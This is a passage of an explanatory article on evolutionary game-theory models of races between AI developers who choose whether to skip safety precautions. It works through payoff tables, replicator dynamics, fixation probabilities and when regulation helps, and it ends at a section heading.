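# Short-term and long-term races in evolutionary models of safe AI development

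## The question the model answers and the ideas it uses

Evolutionary models of AI races are mathematical models of competition between developers of artificial intelligence (AI). Each developer either follows safety precautions or skips them to move faster, and over time developers copy whoever is doing better. When several firms or countries are racing to be first with a new AI technology, a regulator could force all of them to take the precautions. Researchers use these models to study whether such a rule would help, change nothing or do harm.

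Each answer is right for some races, but it is hard to tell which kind of race is under way. If developers would otherwise cut corners and all end up worse off, the rule helps. If they would have been careful anyway, it adds little besides paperwork. If the expense and delay of the precautions outweigh the damage they prevent, the rule does harm, because the benefits of the technology arrive late or never.

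The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco C. Santos and Tom Lenaerts built a model for doing that with a handful of quantities. The two that matter most are how soon somebody can win the race and how likely careless work is to end in disaster. The researchers posted a first version online in July 2019 and published the final one in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in November 2020, as *To Regulate or Not*.

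The researchers turned to theory partly because there was no easy access to data on AI races, so nobody could check how past races had gone under different rules. Regulators of new technology also face the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, regulators can still steer it but cannot foresee its effects. By the time those effects are clear, the technology is so widespread that changing course is slow and expensive. A model can show which facts are worth finding out early, though it does not remove the dilemma.

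Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) describe the direct evidence as limited. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, they begin to add to it by having pairs of people play a race for payoffs. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) covers language models playing the same game.

There is also some doubt about whether "race" is the right word. *To Regulate or Not* refers to an "alleged" race and relies on the Thomas theorem from sociology, which holds that if people believe a situation is real and act on that belief, the consequences are real. The 2026 review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* objects that models in this field mostly assume an arms race or a winner-takes-all contest, while laboratories can also cooperate, for instance on shared safety tests. The model's answers therefore apply only where developers do compete to be first.

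### Imitation in place of foresight

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's outcome depends on what the others do. Each party, or player, has a strategy, which is a rule for how to act. Each combination of strategies gives every player a payoff, a number that measures how well that player does. Traditional game theory assumes that players can work out the best response to everyone else's strategies. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

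The best-known earlier model of an AI race comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 report that appeared as a journal article in 2016. Each team picks a safety level between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. The report calculates the Nash equilibrium of this game. Its teams choose their safety level only once, whereas developers in the later model act over many rounds and can change their behavior.

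In *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, a research agenda for a January 2019 conference in Honolulu, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts identified this as the gap to fill. They turned to evolutionary game theory to find out how teams might adapt over time and which behaviour would emerge in different kinds of race.

Evolutionary game theory began in biology. In 1930 R. A. Fisher used an essentially game-theoretic argument to explain why many species have about as many males as females: members of the scarcer sex can expect more grandchildren, so any imbalance corrects itself. How well a trait does depends on how common it is. But the mathematics doesn't require genes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) explains that "evolution" can also mean cultural evolution, a change in beliefs and norms over time, with imitation taking the place of reproduction.

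In rough outline, an evolutionary model starts with a population of players, each with a fixed strategy. The players meet, play and collect their payoffs. One player then compares its payoff with that of another player picked at random. If the other has done better, the first may adopt the other's strategy, and the larger the difference in payoff, the more likely the switch. Repeating this many times shows which strategy fills the population. The race model uses a closely related rule for switching strategies.

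Developers who imitate others only need to notice who is doing well, whereas the traditional theory assumes they know the whole table of payoffs and reason about what their rivals expect of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this in favour of the evolutionary approach, because experiments have repeatedly found people falling short of the traditional standard of rationality, for example by preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

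It also describes two weaknesses of learning by imitation. Players cannot copy a strategy that nobody is using, and a strategy that does well only because of what others are doing can lose its advantage once they copy it. The second weakness matters a great deal in a race, because a careless developer may prosper because its rivals are careful and therefore slow. Once they become careless too, it is no longer faster than they are.

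A few large AI companies may not resemble a population of imitators, because they employ people to think ahead and have few rivals to copy. The assumption is easier to accept for a crowded field of smaller developers.

The model involves two kinds of copying that are easy to confuse. The first happens within a race, where developers choose in each round between SAFE (follow the precautions, at a cost) and UNSAFE (skip them and move faster). An always-safe developer plays SAFE in every round, an always-unsafe developer plays UNSAFE in every round, and a conditionally safe developer starts with SAFE and then copies its rival's previous move. The second happens outside the race, when developers compare what their strategies have earned over all the rounds and may adopt the strategy of someone more successful. So a conditionally safe developer that plays UNSAFE because its rival just did is still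 following its strategy, and changes strategy only if it becomes, say, an always-unsafe developer.

Conditional strategies of this sort often do well in other repeated games because they reward good behaviour and retaliate against bad. Han and colleagues found in a preliminary two-player version that these strategies do less well in a race. When the prize was large, always-unsafe developers took over the population for a wide range of parameter values. Conditionally safe developers lost because they played safe in the first round, which can be enough to put them behind.

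### How self-interest can leave everyone worse off

Weber and Messick, following the psychologist Robyn Dawes, define a social dilemma as a situation in which each person does better by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, yet everyone would be better off if nobody acted selfishly. One everyday example in Smithson and Foddy is taking a long shower during a drought.

In a town of 100 households that share one reservoir, a long shower gives the household that takes it 3 units of comfort. The water used lowers every household's comfort by 0.05 units, or 5 units in total. A household that considers only its own comfort will take the long shower, because it gains 2.95 units overall whatever its neighbours do. But if all 100 households do this, each gains 3 units and loses 5, so each ends up at −2, compared with 0 if they had all taken short showers.

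Imitation produces the same outcome without any reasoning. The damage falls on everybody equally, so on any given day the households that take long showers are 3 units better off than the rest. Anyone who compares their own result with a neighbour's sees this and is tempted to switch. The habit spreads, and the whole town falls from 0 to −2, even though each switch looks like an improvement to the household that makes it.

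If each long shower took 0.02 units from every household instead of 0.05, long showers would spread just as before. But when everyone took them, each household would end up with 3 − 2 = 1, which is better than the 0 it gets when nobody does, so a ban would make the town worse off. If instead hot water became so expensive that a long shower was a net loss to the household taking it, short showers would spread by themselves and a ban would be unnecessary. So before banning a selfish habit, one has to check both that it is spreading and that the town would be better off if nobody had it than if everybody did.

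An AI race differs from the reservoir in who bears the damage. Han and colleagues contrast it with climate change, where all parties share the risk. In a race, the team that ignores safety is the one most likely to have its product end in disaster. In the basic model, a developer who always ignores safety runs some risk of losing all its gains, but this does not harm its rival. The dilemma can remain even so, because a developer who skips the precautions while its rival takes them wins the whole prize, and that can be worth a considerable risk. If both skip them, they share the prize as two careful developers would, but sooner, and each may lose everything. Whether finishing sooner makes up for that risk depends on how likely the disaster is.

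### The test for regulation

Applying the model means working out separately which behaviour spreads when developers copy the successful and which behaviour they collectively prefer, meaning the one that gives them the higher average payoff when all of them adopt it. A race calls for regulation when these behaviours differ. When they are the same, a rule that reverses the behaviour makes matters worse, though a regulator might still usefully speed up a change that would happen anyway.

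This produces three zones, which the table splits into four cases because the mismatch can run in either direction.

| Behaviour that spreads | Behaviour developers collectively prefer | Zone | Effect of a rule that forces safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | SAFE | Compliance zone | Little or none |
| UNSAFE | SAFE | Dilemma zone of a short-term race | Helps |
| SAFE | UNSAFE | Dilemma zone of a long-term race | Holds developers to the choice that pays them less |
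| UNSAFE | UNSAFE | Innovation zone | Does harm |

Broadly, the compliance zone covers high probabilities of disaster, the dilemma zone intermediate ones, and the innovation zone low ones.

The third row is surprising. Developers there are more cautious than is good for them as a group, and *To Regulate or Not* concludes that a regulator who wants to raise welfare should encourage risk-taking. "Welfare" here is the sum of the developers' payoffs only. It leaves out customers, bystanders and anyone else whom a failed AI system might hurt, so a race in the innovation zone can still leave the public worse off.

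A race is short-term in this model if the final prize, divided by the number of rounds it takes to win, is far larger than what developers earn from the market in each round. Their payoffs then depend almost entirely on winning the race. A race is long-term if the prize is so distant that market earnings determine how developers behave.

In The Conversation's *AI developers often ignore safety in the pursuit of a breakthrough*, an article for general readers, members of the team called short-term races "AI sprints" and long-term races "AI marathons". They advised regulators to focus on sprints first, because developers who overlooked safety always won them. They also warned that regulation could stifle marathons.

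As a rule of thumb, short races call for regulation, but in the model this also depends on the risk of disaster. If disaster is likely enough, careless winners lose their gains so often that other developers stop copying them, and safe behaviour spreads without regulation. If disaster is very unlikely, carelessness spreads and developers as a group are better off for it. A short race needs regulation only when the risk is between these extremes, which is why *To Regulate or Not* cautions against imposing regulation across all levels of risk and all time-scales.

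To apply the model to a particular race, an analyst first writes down what each strategy earns against each of the others and works out from those payoffs which strategy spreads. The analyst then decides whether the race is short-term or long-term, because the zone boundaries differ between the two cases, and finds which zone the race falls in. Since the result depends on the model's assumptions, the analyst next changes them one at a time to see which ones alter the answer. The analyst then compares the predicted behaviour with what people and language models do when they play such a race, and decides about regulation last.

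## Writing down the payoffs of the race

An analyst has to decide what the race is for before calculating any payoffs. According to an article in The Conversation, there are hundreds of AI races with different goals. Some research centres compete to produce AI for digital marketing and others to pair AI with military hardware, and the rivals may be companies or countries. *To Regulate or Not* defines the goal only as "AI supremacy" in some domain X. The prize, the time needed to reach it and the risks along the way all depend on X, so races in different domains need different payoff values.

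### The seven quantities

Two developers compete in rounds, and in each round each chooses SAFE or UNSAFE. Playing SAFE advances a developer one step, and playing UNSAFE advances it s steps, where s is greater than 1. The goal is W steps away, so a developer that always plays SAFE needs W rounds to reach it, and one that always plays UNSAFE needs W/s. If W is 100 and s is 1.5, the first needs 100 rounds and the second about 67.

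W is an average, because nobody knows in advance how much work a new technology will take. *Evolutionary game theory: the mathematics of evolution and collective behaviours* (Han, 2023) describes a race that may end after any round. If the chance of another round is ω, the race lasts 1/(1 − ω) rounds on average, so a W of 100 corresponds to a 99% chance of another round.

The first developer to reach the goal wins the prize, B. If both reach it at the same time, they share the prize. Developers also sell intermediate products. For instance, a company might sell driver-assistance software while it works on a fully self-driving car. The market pays a fixed total of b for these products in each round, which the two developers divide between them.

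A developer pays c in every round in which it plays SAFE, for things like tests and ethical approvals.

The last two quantities are probabilities. The disaster probability, p_r, is the chance that a developer that always plays UNSAFE loses everything it has gained over the whole race. The detection probability, p_fo, is the chance in each round that outsiders discover that a developer has skipped the precautions. If they do, nobody uses its product and it earns nothing from the market in that round, but it stays in the race and can still win the prize. *To Regulate or Not* treats detection as a simple form of regulation, but an alert customer or journalist would have the same effect.

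| Symbol | Meaning | Possible counterpart in a real race | Standard example |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | Average number of rounds a safe developer needs | Development work left before the breakthrough | 100 |
| B | Final prize | Profits from dominating the market | 10,000 |
| b | Market revenue per round, for both developers together | Sales of products released on the way | 4 |
| c | Cost of playing SAFE for one round | Testing, audits, ethical approval | 1 |
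| s | Speed of UNSAFE relative to SAFE | Time saved by skipping tests | 1.5 |
| p_r | Chance that an always-unsafe developer loses all its gains | A failure that ruins the developer | Varies |
| p_fo | Chance per round that unsafe work comes to light and earns nothing | An inspection or a leak | 0 or 0.5 |

The numbers are illustrative, not estimates for a particular industry. In *Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2022) ran the same race on networks of developers with the same values of B, b and c. They varied s from 1 to 5 and both probabilities from 0 to 1, and set W to 100 or 1,000,000.

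B, b and c must be in the same unit of money, and b and c must refer to the same length of round. An analyst who switches from quarterly to monthly rounds must triple W, divide b and c by three, and leave B unchanged.

### The payoffs of a single round

Developers divide the round revenue b in proportion to their speed. It is easiest to begin without detection, so that p_fo is 0.

If both developers play SAFE, they are equally fast, so each receives half of b and pays c. In the standard example, that leaves each with 2 − 1 = 1. If both play UNSAFE, each again receives 2 but pays nothing. If one plays SAFE and the other UNSAFE, their speeds are 1 and 1.5, so the SAFE developer receives 1/2.5 of the revenue, or 1.6, and has 0.6 left after paying c. The UNSAFE developer receives 2.4.

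Fernández Domingos and Han gave the participants in their experiment these four payoffs: 1, 0.6, 2.4 and 2. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) also leaves out detection, because the other parameters were enough to explain its results.

With these numbers, a developer earns more in the round by playing UNSAFE, whatever its rival does. But two careless developers earn 2 each, while two careful ones earn only 1 each, so a single round is not a social dilemma, unlike the long showers. Carelessness can harm developers collectively only through the probability of disaster, which enters the calculation when the payoffs are added up over the whole race.

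Detection changes three of the four payoffs. Suppose p_fo is 0.5, so unsafe work has an even chance of being detected in any round.

- A SAFE developer with an UNSAFE rival receives 1.6 if the rival escapes detection and the whole 4 if it doesn't. The average is 2.8, which leaves 1.8 after the cost of the precautions.
- An UNSAFE developer with a SAFE rival receives 2.4 half of the time and nothing the other half, or 1.2 on average.
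- When both are UNSAFE, each one's result depends on its own luck and on its rival's. Half of the time its own work comes to light and it receives nothing. A quarter of the time only the rival's does, and it receives the whole 4. In the remaining quarter both escape and it receives 2. The average is 1.5.

The table gives the general formulas. In the first column, the first letter is the developer's own move and the second is its rival's, so SU is the payoff of a SAFE developer whose rival plays UNSAFE.

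| Payoff | Formula | p_fo = 0 | p_fo = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS | b/2 − c | 1 | 1 |
| SU | (1 − p_fo) × b/(s + 1) + p_fo × b − c | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| US | (1 − p_fo) × s × b/(s + 1) | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| UU | (1 − p_fo²) × b/2 | 2 | 1.5 |

At this level of detection, a careful developer earns more in a round against a careless rival (1.8) than against another careful one (1), because it often has the market to itself. A developer that cared only about the current round would do best by choosing the opposite of its rival's move. Against a SAFE rival, UNSAFE earns 1.2 and SAFE earns 1, while against an UNSAFE rival, SAFE earns 1.8 and UNSAFE earns 1.5.

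### The payoffs of the whole race

The payoff for the whole race combines the round revenue with the prize, and *To Regulate or Not* expresses it as an average per round. A developer can play one of three strategies: always-safe (AS), always-unsafe (AU) or conditionally safe (CS). Each entry below is the payoff to a developer playing the row strategy against a rival playing the column strategy.

| | Against AS | Against AU | Against CS |
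|---|---|---|---|
| AS | B/(2W) + SS | SU | B/(2W) + SS |
| AU | (1 − p_r) × (sB/W + US) | (1 − p_r) × (sB/(2W) + UU) | (1 − p_r) × [sB/W + (s/W) × (US + (W/s − 1) × UU)] |
| CS | B/(2W) + SS | (s/W) × (SU + (W/s − 1) × UU) | B/(2W) + SS |

The researchers give only the formulas. Putting in the standard values, with p_fo at 0.5, produces these payoffs:

| | Against AS | Against AU | Against CS |
|---|---|---|---|
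| AS | 51 | 1.8 | 51 |
| AU | 151.2 × (1 − p_r) | 76.5 × (1 − p_r) | 151.5 × (1 − p_r) |
| CS | 51 | 1.5 | 51 |

Two always-safe developers finish together after 100 rounds. Each wins 5,000, half of the prize, which comes to 50 per round. Adding the round payoff of 1 gives each developer 51 per round.

When an always-safe developer meets an always-unsafe one, the race ends after about 67 rounds, with the safe developer two thirds of the way to the goal. The safe developer gets none of the prize, only its round payoff of 1.8. If a disaster then ruins the winner, nobody collects the prize, so the safe developer's payoff is unchanged.

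The always-unsafe developer in that race wins all 10,000 in about 67 rounds, or 150 per round. Adding its round payoff of 1.2 brings its average to 151.2 if it avoids disaster. The factor (1 − p_r) accounts for the risk that it doesn't. If p_r is 0.6, the developer loses everything in 60% of races, so its expected payoff is about 60.5 per round.

Two always-unsafe developers also need about 67 rounds, but they share the prize. Each wins 5,000, or 75 per round, and earns another 1.5 each round, for a total of 76.5 per round. Each also runs its own risk of disaster, with probability p_r. When p_r is 0.6, the expected payoff falls to 30.6 per round.

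A conditionally safe developer never stops playing SAFE against a rival that is always-safe or conditionally safe. These races go the same way as a race between two always-safe developers, so 51 appears four times in the table.

Against an always-unsafe rival, it earns SU in the first round and UU in every round after that. The formula adds these payoffs and divides by the number of rounds, W/s, which is the same as multiplying by s/W. The result is about 1.5.

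The careful first round leaves it only half a step behind in a 100-step race, but the winner still gets the whole prize of 10,000.

In this example, switching to UNSAFE lowers the conditionally safe developer's revenue per round to 1.5, compared with the 1.8 an always-safe developer would have earned, because half of its unsafe work is detected. Without detection, the conditionally safe developer would average about 2 and the always-safe one 0.6. These differences are tiny compared with a prize worth 150 per round, but they matter more when the prize is very far away.

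### Assumptions built into the table

Because the payoffs are averages per round, finishing early raises them even when the developer wins no more money. Each developer wins 5,000 from the prize whether both are always safe or both are always unsafe, but this adds 50 per round to the payoff of a safe developer and 75 to that of an unsafe one, who finishes sooner. Fernández Domingos and Han paid their participants according to totals instead. The choice between averages and totals affects the zones of a short-term race.

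A disaster affects only the developer who takes the risk, so an always-safe developer keeps its payoff of 1.8 even if its rival suffers one. *To Regulate or Not* also tests a version of the model in which the safe developer loses part of its payoff too.

The conditionally safe developer's payoff is harder to reconcile with the rest of the model. The text of *To Regulate or Not* states that a developer's risk of disaster is proportional to how often it plays UNSAFE, so one that plays SAFE half the time runs half the risk. Against an always-unsafe developer, a conditionally safe one plays UNSAFE in all but the first of about 67 rounds. Its risk should therefore be about 98.5% of p_r, but its payoff in the table has no factor for disaster.

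A different description of the risk might explain the gap. Cimpeanu and colleagues tie the probability of disaster to how often the *winning* team skipped the precautions, and in the 2026 experiment only a developer who won or tied could suffer a setback. A conditionally safe developer that loses the race would then face no risk of disaster. Whichever reading is right, the missing risk will matter in a long-term race, where conditionally safe developers earn most of their money from the market.

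### Mistakes to avoid when adapting the table

The slower developer gets no share of the prize, although the developers divide the round revenue by speed. Anyone who adapts the table to another race will probably be tempted to divide the prize in the same way. An always-safe developer with an always-unsafe rival would then receive 40% of the prize, or 60 per round, which would raise its payoff from 1.8 to 61.8. It would do better against an unsafe rival than against a safe one, and most of the pressure to cut corners would disappear from the model. The runner-up does earn a good deal in some real markets, and an analyst may want to represent that, but the result is a different race and the published zone boundaries no longer apply to it.

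The opposite problem arises if s is set to 1, meaning that carelessness saves no time. Both developers then finish together and should share the prize, but the formula still gives all of it to the always-unsafe one. The table is valid only when s is greater than 1. Even then, the faster developer wins the whole prize however small its lead, so an analyst should ask whether a lead of a few days would really decide the race.

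An always-unsafe developer wins the prize in W/s rounds, so the prize is worth sB/W per round to it. This is 150 in the standard example, and dividing B by W instead would incorrectly give 100.

The two probabilities are also easy to misapply. A disaster wipes out both the prize and the market revenue, so (1 − p_r) multiplies the whole payoff. Detection affects only the revenue of the round, so p_fo should never reduce the prize. An analyst who thinks detection would also slow a developer down or bar it from winning has to add that effect separately.

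Finally, the formula for two UNSAFE developers contains the square of p_fo. Without the square, the payoff at p_fo = 0.5 falls from 1.5 to 1, because the calculation leaves out the rounds in which only one developer escapes detection and gets the whole market. The version of the model for more than two teams omits the square because it assumes, for simplicity, that the UNSAFE teams in a round are either all detected or all undetected. Its payoffs for two teams therefore differ slightly from those in the table above.

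## Working out which behaviour spreads

The payoff from carelessness falls as it spreads, so the payoff table alone does not show which strategy will win out. An analyst has to track how copying changes the mix of strategies to see where it settles.

One method assumes an infinitely large population and ignores chance. The other, used in *To Regulate or Not*, follows a limited number of developers, who sometimes copy someone less successful than themselves. The first is simpler and shows how much the outcome can depend on the starting point. Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) used both in *Trust or Check* to study how users' trust in AI systems and developers' safety practices change together.

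### An infinitely large population

Suppose that all developers are either always safe or always unsafe, and let x be the share who are always safe. Write Π(AS, AU) for the payoff of an always-safe developer against an always-unsafe rival, and similarly for the other pairings. If every developer is equally likely to race against every other, the two groups earn on average:

f_AS = x × Π(AS, AS) + (1 − x) × Π(AS, AU)

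f_AU = x × Π(AU, AS) + (1 − x) × Π(AU, AU)

The replicator equation turns these payoffs into a direction of change. As Traulsen and Hauert (2008) explain in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, a strategy's share grows when its users earn more than the population average and shrinks when they earn less. With two strategies the equation becomes:

dx/dt = x × (1 − x) × (f_AS − f_AU)

The left side is the speed at which the share of safe developers changes. The last factor sets the direction, so safety spreads whenever safe developers earn more. The factor x × (1 − x) is largest when the population is evenly split and zero when everybody uses the same strategy, because then there is nobody different to copy.

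A rest point is a mix that stays as it is. Two of them, x = 0 and x = 1, always exist. There may be a third in between, where both groups earn the same. To find it, let G_S be the amount by which an always-safe developer out-earns an always-unsafe one when all their rivals are safe, which is Π(AS, AS) − Π(AU, AS). Let G_U be the amount by which the always-unsafe developer out-earns the always-safe one when all their rivals are unsafe, which is Π(AU, AU) − Π(AS, AU). The third rest point is then:

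x* = G_U / (G_U + G_S)

The signs of G_S and G_U determine what happens:

- If G_S is positive and G_U negative, safety wins from any mixed start. With the signs reversed, carelessness does.
- If both are positive, each strategy does better once it is common. Both uniform populations are stable, and x* is the tipping point between them.
- If both are negative, each strategy does better while it is rare, and the population settles at the mix x*.
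- If both are zero, nothing pushes the population either way.

The third case, a stable mix of safe and unsafe behaviour, can arise when only the revenue from each round counts. With p_fo at 0.5 and no risk of disaster, the single-round payoffs lead to a mix of 60% safe and 40% unsafe. In the standard example, the prize is far too large for a stable mix at any value of p_r.

### One race with two stable outcomes

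The figures below come from putting the standard payoffs, with p_fo at 0.5, into these formulas. They are not published results.

At p_r = 0.6, unsafe developers get a higher payoff than safe ones, both against a safe rival (60.5 compared with 51) and against an unsafe one (30.6 compared with 1.8). Unsafe behaviour therefore takes over any population that starts with a mix of the two, even though everyone then gets 30.6 instead of the 51 they would get if all were safe.

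At p_r = 0.9, an always-unsafe developer earns 15.1 against a safe rival, while a safe developer would earn 51. Against an unsafe rival, the always-unsafe developer earns 7.65, while a safe one would earn 1.8. So G_S is 35.88, G_U is 5.85, and the tipping point is 5.85/41.73, or about 14% safe developers. If 10% of developers are safe, they average 6.7 while the unsafe ones average 8.4, and safe behaviour dies out. If 20% are safe, they have enough safe rivals to share prizes with, so they average 11.6 against 9.1 and safe behaviour takes over.

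| Disaster probability p_r | Safe share above which safety takes over | Long-run favourite in a finite population |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | Never takes over | Always-unsafe |
| 0.70 | 79% | Always-unsafe |
| 0.75 | 57% | Always-unsafe |
| 0.80 | 39% | Always-safe |
| 0.90 | 14% | Always-safe |
| 0.98 | Takes over from any mixed start | Always-safe |

A population of only careful developers and a population of only careless ones are both stable when p_r lies between about 0.66 and 0.98. Below that range, a lone careless developer does well among careful ones. Above it, disaster is so likely that a careful developer earning 1.8 per round does better than a careless one, even if it loses every race.

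The last column of the table comes from the second method. In the rows for 0.70 and 0.75, a population that starts out safe enough stays safe, yet carelessness is favoured in the long run, which is why it is worth using both methods.

### Copying with mistakes

In the finite model, a developer that compares its payoff with another's adopts the other's strategy with this probability:

1 / (1 + e^(−β × (the other's payoff − own payoff)))

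This is the Fermi rule, named after a formula in physics. If the two payoffs are equal, the chance of switching is one half. The intensity of selection, β (beta), sets how strongly payoffs influence the choice. At β = 0 developers ignore payoffs and switch with probability one half, and at very high β they always copy the more successful developer. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), who combined this rule with finite populations in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, compare β to an inverse temperature, so a low β corresponds to a hot system, whose movements are more random.

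In a population of 99 always-safe developers and one always-unsafe developer, with p_r at 0.6, the unsafe one earns about 60.5 and the safe ones about 50.5. A safe developer that compares itself with the unsafe one has a 52% chance of switching if β is 0.01, 73% if β is 0.1, and more than 99.9% if β is 1. *To Regulate or Not* mostly uses 0.1, so its developers make the wrong choice fairly often when payoffs are close.

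In a very large population these mistakes average out. Traulsen and colleagues show that the safe share then rises when safe behaviour has the higher payoff and falls when it has the lower, as under the replicator equation, so the rest points are the same. But the speed differs, and *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010) points out that the Fermi rule does not reproduce the replicator equation exactly.

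In a small population, luck can carry a strategy all the way to extinction or to complete takeover. The fixation probability, written ρ, is the chance that a single developer with a new strategy ends up with the whole population following it. Let Z be the number of developers, and let D_j be the payoff advantage of the newcomers when there are j of them. Their number goes up or down by one at a time, and the chance of a fall divided by the chance of a rise is r_j = e^(−β × D_j). The fixation probability is then:

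ρ = 1 / (1 + r_1 + r_1 × r_2 + … + r_1 × r_2 × … × r_(Z−1))

If the new strategy brings no advantage or disadvantage, every r_j equals 1 and ρ is 1/Z, or 1% in a population of 100. In the example with p_r at 0.6 and β at 0.1, the formula gives the lone unsafe developer a 64% chance of taking over. When it fails to take over, it has usually copied a safe developer before many others could copy it.

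A lone safe developer in a careless population has a much harder time spreading its strategy. Even at p_r = 0.9, the strategy has only about a 0.1% chance of taking over, because it has to reach about 15 developers by luck before it becomes advantageous.

### Rare experiments and the stationary distribution

Imitation alone would stop once every developer used the same strategy, so developers in the model also occasionally try a strategy at random, which biologists would call a mutation. *To Regulate or Not* assumes that this happens so rarely that each new strategy either takes over or disappears before the next one arrives. At almost any moment, therefore, all developers use the same strategy, which may be always safe, always unsafe or conditionally safe.

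Under this assumption, the analyst needs only three states, each with all 100 developers using the same strategy, and the chances of moving between them, rather than every possible mix of strategies. When a mutation occurs, each of the two absent strategies is equally likely to appear, so the chance of moving from one uniform population to another is half the new strategy's fixation probability.

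Over a long enough time, the population spends a fixed fraction of its time in each state. These fractions make up the stationary distribution. If only always-safe and always-unsafe developers exist, the fraction of time in the all-safe state is:

ρ_S / (ρ_S + ρ_U)

Here ρ_S is the chance that one safe developer takes over an unsafe population, and ρ_U is the chance of the reverse.

With all three strategies available and p_r at 0.9, the population spends about half its time with everyone always-safe and half with everyone conditionally safe. These two strategies earn the same against each other, so each replaces the other only by chance, with a probability of 1%. Everybody plays SAFE in both states.

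*Stochastic Evolutionary Dynamics of Trust Games with Asymmetric Parameters* (2020) cites 1/(Z × ln Z) as the rate below which random experiments, or mutations, are rare enough, where Z is the population size and ln is the natural logarithm. For 100 developers this is about 0.002, or one mutation in every 460 updates. In that study's simulations, with one mutation in 10,000 updates, the populations were uniform 98% of the time.

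Real people seem to experiment much more. Fernández Domingos and Han fitted an evolutionary model to their participants' choices and found the best match at a mutation rate of 0.05, more than 20 times the threshold. They calculated the stationary distribution over all possible mixes instead of using the shortcut. The full calculation is also the better choice for an analyst who expects developers to try new approaches often.

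### The risk-dominance inequality

Nobody needs to calculate the fixation probabilities just to find the long-run favourite. Under the Fermi rule, most of the terms cancel when one is divided by the other:

ρ_S / ρ_U = e^(β × D)

D is the payoff advantage of safe developers, added up over every mix from one safe developer to Z − 1 of them. Carrying out the addition gives:

D = (Z/2 − 1) × [Π(AS, AS) − Π(AU, AU)] + (Z/2) × [Π(AS, AU) − Π(AU, AS)]

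If D is positive, a safe developer is more likely to take over an unsafe population than the other way round. In a large population the −1 makes hardly any difference, so the condition becomes:

Π(AS, AS) + Π(AS, AU) > Π(AU, AS) + Π(AU, AU)

When this inequality holds, always-safe is risk-dominant over always-unsafe, which means it earns more on average when half of a developer's rivals are safe and half are unsafe. Each side of the inequality is twice a strategy's average payoff in that case. In a race with two stable outcomes, the risk-dominant strategy is also the one that takes over from the larger range of starting points, so safety is risk-dominant exactly when the tipping point x* is below 50%.

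In the standard example, the left side is 51 + 1.8 = 52.8 and the right side is (151.2 + 76.5) × (1 − p_r) = 227.7 × (1 − p_r), so safety is risk-dominant once p_r exceeds about 0.77. *To Regulate or Not* gives 0.78 because its simplified formula for short races leaves out the small amounts developers earn each round.

Comparing conditionally safe developers with always-unsafe ones by the same test also gives 0.77. Leaving the conditional strategy out of a short race therefore makes little difference, and the researchers found similar results with and without it.

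### Where the two methods disagree

When p_r is between 0.66 and 0.77, an all-safe population is stable, but unsafe behaviour is risk-dominant. Suppose p_r is 0.7 and everybody starts out safe. An unsafe newcomer earns about 45 while the others earn 51, so under the replicator equation its strategy dies out. More than a fifth of developers would have to become unsafe at the same time for the rest to follow.

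In the finite model, the safe population eventually becomes unsafe, because a chance run of developers copying less successful rivals pushes unsafe behaviour past the tipping point. After that, the population hardly ever returns to safety. In the stationary distribution for 100 developers and β = 0.1, it spends almost all of its time in the all-unsafe state.

A safe population can last a very long time before unsafe developers take over. In this example, only about one unsafe newcomer in 2,600 takes over. If one update in 1,000 is a random experiment, the safe population lasts about 2.6 million updates on average, or 26,000 per developer. If each developer reconsidered its safety policy every month, that would be more than 2,000 years.

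For a regulator, the industry's starting point may well matter more than which behaviour is favoured in the long run. If the industry is already careful and p_r is 0.7, where carelessness is favoured, the practical task is to prevent a large group from defecting together. Above 0.77, a careless industry can stay careless even though safety is favoured. At p_r = 0.9, a temporary rule that got the safe share comfortably above 14% could be enough, since safe behaviour would then spread by imitation.

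*To Regulate or Not* uses the risk-dominance inequality to draw its zones, so they show only which behaviour is favoured in the long run. For a race that falls between the two thresholds, an analyst should also report the tipping point and, if possible, how many developers are currently careful.

### What selection intensity and population size change

The intensity of selection β multiplies D, so it affects how strongly the population favours one strategy but not which one. The next table gives the share of time a population of 100 spends with every member playing always-safe when the only other strategy is always-unsafe.

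| β | p_r = 0.6 | p_r = 0.7 | p_r = 0.8 | p_r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 13% | 31% | 58% | 81% |
| 0.01 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 96% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

In every row the share passes 50% at the same p_r, about 0.77. The researchers repeated their short-race calculations with these three values of β, and the boundaries between the zones still held.

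β does change how easily a new strategy gets started. At p_r = 0.9, a lone safe developer has a 1.3% chance of taking over if β is 0.001, slightly above the 1% expected by chance alone. If β is 0.1, it has only a 0.1% chance. Weak selection makes it easier to get through the early phase, when safety is a disadvantage. According to Traulsen and Hauert, a newcomer in a large population under weak selection is more likely to take over than by chance alone if its tipping point is below one third. This rule fails when selection is strong.

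A larger population makes the long-run preference more extreme, as a higher β does, but it also makes takeovers by a behaviour that selection initially opposes far rarer. With 1,000 developers instead of 100, the lone safe developer's chance of taking over falls from 0.1% to about 3 in 10^20. Safety is still favoured in the long run in theory, but a careless population of that size would in practice stay careless, as the replicator equation predicts.

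The second effect matters in small populations, where D does not simplify as neatly. Safety becomes favoured at p_r = 0.77 with 100 developers, at 0.80 with 10 and at 0.84 with 5. Developers do not race against themselves, so in a small population a careless developer faces a larger share of careful rivals than a careful developer does. Analysts applying the model to a handful of large AI companies should therefore use the full expression for D.

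### Running the dynamics and reading the result

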